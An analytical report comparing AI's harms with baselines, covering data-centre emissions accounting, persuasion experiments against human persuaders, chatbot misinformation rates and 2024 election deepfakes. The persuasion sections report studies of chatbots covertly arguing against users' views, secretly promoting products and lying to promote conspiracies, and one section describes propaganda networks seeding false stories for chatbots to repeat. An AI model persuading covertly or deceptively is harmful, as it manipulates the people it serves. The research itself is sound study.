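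In July 2026 the protocol's board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches rather than one. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that a second consultation was due later in the year and the new standard in 2027. Some companies are moving sooner, including Google, which began using hourly certificates in 2025, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals, will make major energy users disclose how well their purchases match their use each hour.

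Better Scope 2 figures would still be attributional. The GHG Protocol is working on consequential methods separately. It opened a consultation on them for the electricity sector alongside the one on Scope 2 (GHG Protocol, 2026), and its *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* describes plans to report the impact of companies' actions separately from their emissions totals. For now, anyone quoting a technology company's electricity emissions should give both Scope 2 figures and avoid presenting either as the harm caused by AI.

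### Will AI avoid more emissions than it causes?

Supporters of AI argue that it shouldn't be judged by its own emissions alone, because it can also cut emissions elsewhere. The best-known independent estimate comes from the IEA. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes its finding that broad use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by the equivalent of about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, for example by fitting more renewable power into grids and detecting methane leaks. illuminem gives the amount as 1.4 billion tonnes. In its latest projection, the IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes that year, a quarter of the possible savings.

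The two figures in that comparison have different baselines. The 350 million tonnes come from the IEA's central projection, while the 1.4 billion tonnes in savings depend on companies and governments adopting AI tools far more widely than they otherwise would. The IEA saw "currently no momentum" that would ensure this and warned that the effect in 2035 could be marginal. Subtracting one figure from the other also doesn't show what giving up AI would do to emissions, because data centres also do other work and methane detection needs only a small part of their capacity.

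Google claims in its *2026 Environmental Report* that nine of its products helped others cut emissions by 41 million tonnes in 2025. Brandt calls this roughly three times Google's own emissions, but that ratio uses a company measure that leaves out part of the supply chain. With the totals in EY's report, which include the whole reported supply chain, the savings are about 2.2 times Alphabet's market-based emissions and 1.3 times its location-based emissions.

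The 41 million tonnes also depend on what users would have done without the products. The nine products include Nest thermostats, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, tools for planning solar panels, a project on aircraft contrails, and Waymo's driverless taxis. To estimate the savings from a thermostat, an analyst has to decide whether the household would otherwise have had an older programmable thermostat or none. For an electric taxi, the result depends on whether the passenger would have taken a petrol car, a bus or no trip at all. Google counts driverless taxis as a saving, while the IEA says a shift from public transport to driverless cars could cancel some of AI's benefits.

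Most of these products don't need generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. Thermostats and route planners used machine learning well before ChatGPT, and they can run without the huge new data centres that the current boom requires. This is the best point in *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026). Joshi, a climate writer, accuses technology companies of using older, low-energy AI to justify newer systems that use more energy. If a company is deciding whether to build a data centre for chatbots, the savings from thermostats are irrelevant unless the chatbots make the thermostats better.

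*The AI Climate Hoax*, a February 2026 report by campaign groups that Joshi also co-wrote, traced Google's earlier claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030 to a consultancy's rough extrapolation. Joshi says Google has since dropped the claim. He also says generative AI "almost certainly" caused the growth in Google's electricity use from 31 to 43 TWh in one year, but he infers this from the size of the rise, without a breakdown by product. The inference is plausible, given how fast AI-focused data centres are growing everywhere, but it doesn't establish how much of the 12 TWh went to search, video or cloud customers.

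Google separately reports that it avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in its own operations and supply chain. The baseline is a 2025 in which Google took no action on efficiency or clean power, and Brandt says the company's footprint would then have been five times as large. That scenario is hard to believe, because Google would have bought more efficient chips to save money even if it had cared nothing about the climate. And if computing had stayed as inefficient as the baseline assumes, Google could not have afforded nearly as much of it.

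### When cheaper services raise total use

Lower costs can create new demand, which economists call a rebound effect. Suppose AI route planning cuts the fuel used per delivery by 10%. If the number of deliveries stays the same, total fuel use also falls by 10%. If cheaper delivery leads people to order 5% more, total fuel use falls by only 5.5%, and if they order 12% more, it rises by 0.8%. Multiplying the saving per delivery by today's larger number of deliveries therefore overstates avoided emissions, because it includes savings on extra orders that nobody would have placed without the lower price.

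The IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Unless the power went to something else, they must have done at least fifteen times as much work as the year before, measured in tasks of the old kind. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI text answer would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' total, so such answers can't explain much of the growth. People and companies moved on to more demanding tasks such as video, reasoning and agents. Some of that growth came from lower costs and some from new model capabilities, but the electricity totals don't separate the two.

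AI could also raise energy use by making the whole economy grow faster. In its 2026 update, the IEA estimates that this would raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4% compared with a world without the boost. It also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules by then, about 3% of final energy consumption, if adopters overcome the barriers to using them. Data centres would use roughly another 1% in the agency's 2025 base case. The percentages don't share exactly the same denominator, but combining them gives a rough range from a net saving of 1% to a net increase of 2%.

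Whether AI raises or lowers energy use depends partly on whether the world without AI has a smaller economy. An analyst who compares two equally rich worlds leaves out the extra energy used because of AI-driven growth, and so is more likely to report a saving. Including that energy makes AI look worse on energy use, but people in the world without AI would then also be poorer, and a full account of harm and benefit would have to include that.

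## Persuasion: AI against silence, written text and human persuaders

Campaigns, charities and governments tried to change people's minds long before chatbots existed, so the harm a persuasive chatbot could do depends on what people would otherwise have read, watched or heard. Researchers have compared AI with no message at all, written text, human-written propaganda, video advertisements and trained human persuaders. Even early language models were more persuasive than no message, but AI has clearly outperformed advertisements and experts only in experiments run since August 2025.

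### How researchers measure a change of mind

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot for several minutes and then rate their agreement again. A control group also gives two ratings but does something unrelated in between, such as chatting about a non-political topic. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run some of the largest such experiments, measures persuasion as the difference between the two groups' opinions afterwards. Comparing the groups accounts for the drift in people's answers when they consider the same question twice.

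Depending on the experiment, a "point" can mean a point on the 0–100 scale or a percentage point in the share of people who support a policy. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 gains 10 points on the scale and counts as a new supporter, while someone who moves from 5 to 35 gains 30 points but does not change the share of supporters. Comparisons within a study are therefore much safer than comparisons between studies.

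### Silence, written text and propaganda

Two large studies of political conversations with chatbots appeared in December 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*) covered 19 models and 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*) assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

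AEI, an American think tank, adds that 3.9 points is about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That average comes from earlier experiments with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) warn in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that baselines taken from other experiments may not transfer, because the participants and settings differ.

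The *Science* study also compared conversation with static text. GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) further. The short text achieved only about two-thirds of what a conversation did, but a campaign can send it to millions of people who would never agree to a conversation.

In the best-known comparison with real propaganda, published in 2024, Goldstein and colleagues tested 8,221 Americans using articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and imitations by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24% of people agreed with the propagandists' claims without reading an article, compared with 47% after reading the real propaganda and 44% after reading GPT-3's version. GPT-3's version therefore raised agreement by about 19 percentage points, and the original by about 23. When a person edited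 the instructions and picked the best articles, GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals.

This result looks alarming compared with showing people no message, but much less so compared with what propagandists were already writing. A government with a propaganda office would mainly have saved money on writers, while a small group that could not afford writers would have gained nearly all 19 points.

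### Video advertisements

Early tests against advertisements found no advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people in total. In the first, a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. More than half of each effect remained five weeks later. In the second, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

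Chen, Kalla and Le published experiments in 2026 that used later models and found an advantage for AI. The first experiment had 12,988 participants. The table shows the change in the share of people who took the side being argued.

| Issue | Chatbots | Video advertisement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| College tuition for illegal immigrants | 20.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Minimum wage | 13.6 | 5.9 | 7.7 |

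The minimum-wage row is weaker evidence. A technical fault made the advertisement appear as a blank page, so the researchers used the result from their 2025 study instead. They adjusted that result from 9.7 points to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. Without the adjustment, AI's lead would be about half as large, at 3.9 points.

Talking to the chatbot also took longer than watching a short advertisement, since the chatbot wrote 614 words in the median conversation. The experiment shows which treatment is more persuasive among people who complete it, but a campaign also has to consider how many people would complete each one.

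### Debate champions and canvassers

In mid-2026, Tappin wrote that there was still no reliable evidence on whether AI could out-persuade trained, motivated people such as doorstep canvassers. A study he worked on, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), has since supplied much of that evidence. It analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments, the first three on British policy issues. The table shows effects in points on a 0–100 agreement scale, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

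| Human persuaders | Conversations | Effect of humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points, 2.7 times that of an ordinary online worker but only 1.6 times that of a debater. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

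AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI is the right comparator for someone asking whether AI argues better than people at similar length and speed. For a campaign choosing between software and staff, the right comparator is the unrestricted AI, because nobody would impose those limits in practice.

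In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people had a conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, they raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI's effect was more than three times as large, although the study's first version put the ratio at nearly three. The ratio is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence difference between AI and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

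The persuaders' preparation and pay make these human baselines demanding, but the typed format and its rules make them less so. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, but here they had to type to strangers. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. The result therefore covers typed conversation, and the doorstep comparison that Tappin described is still open.

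Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which reduced AI's lead from 5.6 points to 1.5. The later figures are more relevant to a campaign that holds these conversations in January for a November election. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

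### Open and covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, people sat through a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and divided them into three groups:

- The first group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
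- The second group had an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The ordinary chatbot was the baseline for both figures, so the choice of comparator can't explain the gap. In standard deviations, which use more of the information in people's answers, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36. The open conversation was therefore about 11 times as effective by one measure and 21 times by the other. (Rounding the smaller effect to 1 point makes the second ratio very approximate.)

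Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That is a reasonable inference for political opinions, but the small average effect could mean either that the policy rarely came up or that covert argument works badly even when it does. If the effect was small mainly because the policy rarely came up, it could be much larger for a subject that people ask about every day.

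Covert persuasion can work well in shopping. In the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot that secretly promoted some of the titles. People using the chatbot picked the promoted books nearly three times as often as those using the search engine. They had come to choose a book and probably had no firm opinion about which one, whereas in the political experiment the AI had to wait for the subject to come up and then argue against a view people already held.

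### From a conversation to an election

An election result depends on how many people a message reaches as well as how it affects each of them. People in an experiment have agreed to a conversation, often for pay, while a campaign has to win their attention first. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the *Nature* study, calls getting people to engage with a chatbot a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (under 1%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI. This figure is second-hand and comes from a single attempt.

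In an invented example, a district has 100,000 voters. A campaign can show them a video advertisement or invite them to talk to its chatbot. In the last row, somebody who controls a popular chatbot makes it argue covertly.

| Method | People reached | Share of them won over | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | 60,000 | 1% | 600 |
| Open conversation | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Covert argument in a popular chatbot | 40,000 | 1% | 400 |

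The open conversation is ten times as persuasive per person as the advertisement but gains a sixth as many votes. If the campaign spent its advertising money on the chatbot instead, it would gain 500 fewer votes. To match the advertisement, it would need 6,000 people to accept the invitation rather than 1,000.

Suppose the campaign keeps the advertisement and adds the chatbot. If the 1,000 people who talk to the chatbot would all have watched the advertisement, and it would have won over 10 of them, the chatbot has added 90 votes rather than 100. It would have added all 100 if the campaign could not have reached those people in any other way.

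The last row is a reason not to dismiss the 1-point effect of covert argument. An effect that is negligible for one person could matter in a close race if it reached enough people, and hundreds of millions already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. But Velez and colleagues measured that effect on a policy opinion, and changing someone's opinion on one policy usually won't change their vote.

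Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with $100 with ordinary campaign methods. They still thought chatbots posed little additional threat at the time, because campaigns could expand advertising much more easily. Newer models persuade better, which should lower the cost per voter, but they don't make people more willing to talk about politics.

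#### When the other side has a chatbot too

Suppose the opposing party in the example launches an equally persuasive chatbot and also wins 100 votes. Neither side gains votes overall, although a trial of either chatbot would correctly show that it persuades 10% of the people who use it. If only 600 people talk to the opponent's chatbot, the first campaign keeps a net gain of 40 votes.

Even when both sides have equal access to AI, its effects may not be equal. In their second experiment, run with later models and 6,157 people in November 2025, Chen and colleagues had chatbots argue against whatever view each participant already held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of the two policies 26 percentage points towards support but moved supporters only 12 points towards opposition, and the other models showed the same pattern. Because supporters and opponents are different people, the gap may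 have arisen because opponents were easier to persuade, rather than because the models argued better for the policies.

An opponent can also attack the chatbot's credibility. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The chatbot persuaded people less when they had first read that it was biased against their party. Such attacks weaken accurate corrections as well as propaganda.

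Even if rival campaigns cancel each other out, the companies that supply the models could gain influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could give one side an advantage by choosing which positions its models will argue for. An experiment that compares one campaign's chatbot with silence can't measure this influence.

There is little evidence from real politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign that the large effects in experiments have carried over to the real world, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks they probably have not. This fits the arithmetic above. We would also expect to see no sign of an effect if AI were shifting elections by a fraction of a point, because nobody can observe the same election without chatbots.

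### More persuasion or more deception?

A chatbot that changes votes with accurate information and fair arguments isn't obviously doing harm. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. All the effects above are measures of how much people changed their minds, so they can't show whether people ended up better or worse informed.

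In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie substantially raised belief when they argued for a theory and lowered it when they argued against one, and neither direction was consistently more persuasive. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

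A similar restriction weakens honest persuasion much less. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that was not told to persuade, and simply offered relevant facts and counterarguments, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. This was not detectably worse than an AI told to persuade. An AI that could not use facts reduced belief by only 3.8 points.

People are bad at telling which facts are true. In the debater and canvasser experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the earlier *Science* study found that the chatbots offering the most information were the most persuasive and also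 made the most inaccurate claims.

Whether this is worse than ordinary politics depends on how accurate ordinary politics is. Tappin notes that political advertisements are full of spin and cherry-picking, so even a quite inaccurate chatbot could mislead people less than the advertisement it replaced. That is plausible, but these experiments did not include the same fact-checking for advertisements as for chatbots. The closest measured baseline is the human persuaders in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Some models were more accurate than the human average, and others were far less accurate. Fact-checking would also miss much of the spin, because an advertisement can mislead with a true but carefully selected number.

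Accuracy rates can also mislead when one side makes many more claims. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters made about 3 before coaching. Suppose that 10% of the AI's claims and 20% of the debaters' claims were false. The AI would have half the error rate but would make 3.7 false claims per conversation on average, compared with 0.6 for the debaters. Reach can reverse this ranking again. In the invented district, 1,000 conversations with that chatbot would deliver 3,700 false claims, while an advertisement with a single false claim would deliver that claim 60,000 times.

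## False information: chatbot errors and AI-made fakes

People often confuse the worry that chatbots misinform people who ask them honest questions with the worry that people use AI to flood public debate with fakes. We should compare chatbot errors with what the person would otherwise have read, and fakes with how much false material people were already spreading without AI.

### Error rates with nothing to compare them to

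The best-known error rate for chatbots and news, 45%, comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists reviewed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one "significant" issue in 45%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the figure in July 2026, next to a survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news.

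The most common problem in that 45% was sourcing, which affected 31% of all answers and included problems such as citing a page that did not support the claim or citing nothing. Gemini raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Only 20% of answers, less than half of the 45%, had significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader. That 20% is the better measure of how often the assistants got the news badly wrong.

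The EBU's questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen to elicit errors. Human journalists would also disagree about some of the answers. Excluding sourcing problems, reviewers found significant issues in 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The reviewers in the EBU study did not assess news articles or search results by the rules they used for the assistants' answers. The EBU accepts that all media organisations occasionally make errors of this kind and says they have ways of correcting them, but it did not measure how often such errors occur. The study's only baseline is an earlier round of tests. Among answers reviewed by the BBC, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, so the assistants had probably improved. This comparison doesn't show whether a reader would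 do better to ask a chatbot or open a news site.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, instead bases its questions on false claims that are already spreading online and counts an error when a chatbot repeats one. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% in January 2026, based on 11 chatbots and ten false claims.

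Much of the near-doubling in 2025 came from a drop in refusals. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's explanation that chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Response to a question about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
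| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots gave more false answers and also more correct ones. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, so accuracy fell, but the error rate did not double. Whether users were worse off in 2025 depends on what people did in 2024 when a chatbot refused to answer. Some would have given up, and others would have found the false claim on a website.

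NewsGuard's rate also doesn't apply to chatbot answers in general. If one question in 50 were about the kind of false claim NewsGuard picks, and chatbots repeated the claim in 28% of their answers to those questions, about 0.6% of all answers would repeat such a claim.

Health audits have the same gap. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports a test of five chatbots with 250 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that their deliberately adversarial questions may have overstated the problem. But Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* describes a study in which language models often gave more focused and relevant answers to health questions than search engines did. Both findings could be right, because chatbots can often be wrong and still give better answers than search engines.

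### Chatbots against search engines and experts

Chatbots look much better in experiments with a control group. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative US survey experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, use Google or answer without help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users.

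A later British experiment had the same result with more topics and newer models. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*) asked 1,147 people how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a no-research baseline.

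Doing research raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones, by almost the same amount whether people used a chatbot or a search engine. On the statistical model's scale, research widened the gap between true and false by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that by 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). The trial found no sign of a difference between the tools, but it did not rule out a modest one, because the interval extends beyond the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Even the upper end of the interval, 0.13, is half the effect of research itself. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

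Averages over four heavily covered topics can hide failures on obscure ones. In *The Chat Chamber Effect*, participants used ChatGPT 3.5 or Google to find out how many LGBTQIA+ people had served as elected representatives in India and Ireland. The chatbot sometimes gave wrong answers that suited the users' views, and users did not check them.

Both sides of the comparison have changed since these experiments. Luettgau and colleagues compared search engines that had no AI with chatbots that mostly relied on what they had learned in training. Today's chatbots search the web, and search engines put AI summaries above their links.

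NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared six chatbots with four search engines. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They ran the 30 questions through each product in July 2026. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15%). The search engines' AI summaries failed more often than their ordinary links, although Google's summaries did well and Bing's did badly.

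The ranking depends on how strictly we define failure. Chatbots fully debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and nearly a fifth of their answers were muddled. Counting muddled answers as failures raises the chatbots' failure rate to about 25%, higher than the search engines' 15%. But that comparison would be unfair to the chatbots, because a page of search results passed if a single relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, even though the user still had to find and open that link.

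One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex. If it accounted for, say, 12 of the 18 search failures, the other three would have failed 7% of the time, the same as the chatbots. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and not typical of what people ask. That objection is fair if someone uses the results to estimate how often chatbots mislead people overall, but it matters less for a comparison in which every product got the same questions.

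#### Against expert writing

Chatbots do less well when the baseline is text written by experts. Tappin describes a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, with scientific information from bodies such as the World Health Organization. In some experiments, people who used the chatbot ended up with beliefs at least as accurate as those of people who read the expert information, and in others their beliefs were less accurate. He also cites a study in which fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 did less to help people tell true headlines from false ones than fact-checks that researchers wrote following best practice. He notes that most of this research used models that are now a year or two old.

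On roughly the same question, chatbots are better than no research, about equal to a web search and sometimes worse than experts. The expert baseline suits a health agency deciding whether to send people to a chatbot or to its own leaflet. It is less useful for judging the effect of chatbots on the public, because few people with a question about vaccines would otherwise have read an official report.

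An agency can also combine a chatbot with its official guide. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and others a traditional digital guide. Voters with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than those with the digital guide.

Chatbots also depend on the experts they compete with. Abu-Fadel reports research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that none had addressed. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models still repeated false claims after it had published corrections. If chatbots draw readers and money away from newsrooms, both chatbots and search engines will have fewer fact-checks to find.

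### Counting election fakes

Before the 2024 elections, many people predicted that AI would swamp voters with convincing fakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked this prediction against all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide.

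They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake made without AI, using a photo editor, a video editor or an actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

They also compared AI fakes with "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing or by misusing real footage. In one cheap fake, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued misinformation about the 2024 US election, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

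These comparisons are good evidence that AI was not the main source of fakes in 2024, but weaker evidence about how much AI added to the total. In the US catalogue, AI raised the total by 14% if none of the AI fakes would otherwise have been made, and by nothing if each one replaced a fake made without AI.

The cost comparison also depends on the number of fakes. The best-known fake of the year was a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Its maker said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. If an impersonator would have charged $300, AI saved $299 on that recording, which is too little to matter to a political consultant. On 10,000 different recordings, it would save about $3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan show that people could have made each fake without AI, but not that they would have made as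 many.

#### Is there an audience for more?

They reply that extra supply of misinformation does little without extra demand. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued similarly in 2023 that anyone who wants false stories can already find plenty, so new ones mostly compete for the same limited attention. On this view, misinformation mainly reaches partisans who already agree with it and don't need a polished video to convince them. Schneier adds in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that people share political material partly as a social signal, and a crude fake serves that purpose as well as a good one.

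Some later research supports the conclusion but gives different reasons. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because being caught in a deception could damage their reputation or lead to legal action. If these risks are what restrain them, the restraint could disappear wherever nobody enforces the law or voters stop caring. Ordinary users are not producing much propaganda either. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages in the conversations it analysed, though a small number of propagandists could still produce a great deal.

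The demand argument depends on a fake having to win a person's attention. Since 2025 that has become less true, because chatbots search the web for people. The Decoder reported that Russian propaganda networks were systematically targeting AI models. In August 2025, the month before Moldova's parliamentary election, NewsGuard tested whether chatbots would repeat a Russian operation's false story that the speaker of parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Even if no voters visit a website, it could affect the chatbot answers many of them read. According to NPR, Wack's research found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, so supply matters for chatbot answers.

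In the NPR test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results linked to them, so propagandists seem to have gained no special advantage from AI answers compared with ordinary search, at least in English. The counts of fakes all describe 2024. Voice and video generators have improved a great deal since then, so the 2024 ratios are a poor guide to how many fakes voters saw in the elections of 2025 and 2026.

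### What the counts leave out

A database of known fakes contains only those that somebody noticed. Better fakes are less likely to be noticed, so the count could stay low even as fakes improved. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that *WIRED*'s list may be missing many entries, but point out that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, covering a longer period, had only 133 entries.

The overlap between the two lists would be more informative than their similar length, since reporters may have found the same conspicuous cases for both. Suppose 40 fakes appeared on both lists. The *WIRED* list would then include 40 of the other list's 133, or 30%, and if it included 30% of all fakes, there were about 260 in total. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. But the method assumes that every fake is equally easy to find, and a fake good enough to fool everyone would be missing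 from both lists.

Election claims are also a favourable case for the sceptics. Kapoor and Narayanan treat fraud and sexual images as separate problems, and the demand argument applies to neither. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice has to convince one frightened parent who doesn't want to believe the story, so the quality of the fake matters a lot. A fake sexual image can humiliate the person it depicts even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. It is defensible to conclude from the 2024 evidence that AI has not changed political misinformation much, but not that deepfakes are harmless.

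Even within politics, counting fakes misses some effects. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, which Kapoor and Narayanan call a real danger. Researchers also disagree about the effects of the fakes that circulated. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the main false stories of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between partisans.

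The comparison with cheap fakes can also make a bad situation look acceptable. If voters already see a lot of false material, a technology that adds 14% looks minor, and the more they already see, the smaller the addition looks. Both the added 14% and the existing material still matter. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the existing level a problem, and want people to pay less attention to the software and more to the decline of journalism and to political polarisation.

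### The data that would test the claim

To find out whether AI has increased political misinformation, researchers would need to compare how much false material people saw before generative AI with how much they see now. For example, they could check 10,000 views of political posts from 2021 and 10,000 from this year.

| False posts per 10,000 views | 2021 | Now, if AI fakes are extra | Now, if AI fakes replace others |
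|---|---|---|---|
| Made without AI | 300 | 300 | 260 |
| Made with AI | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 340 | 300 |

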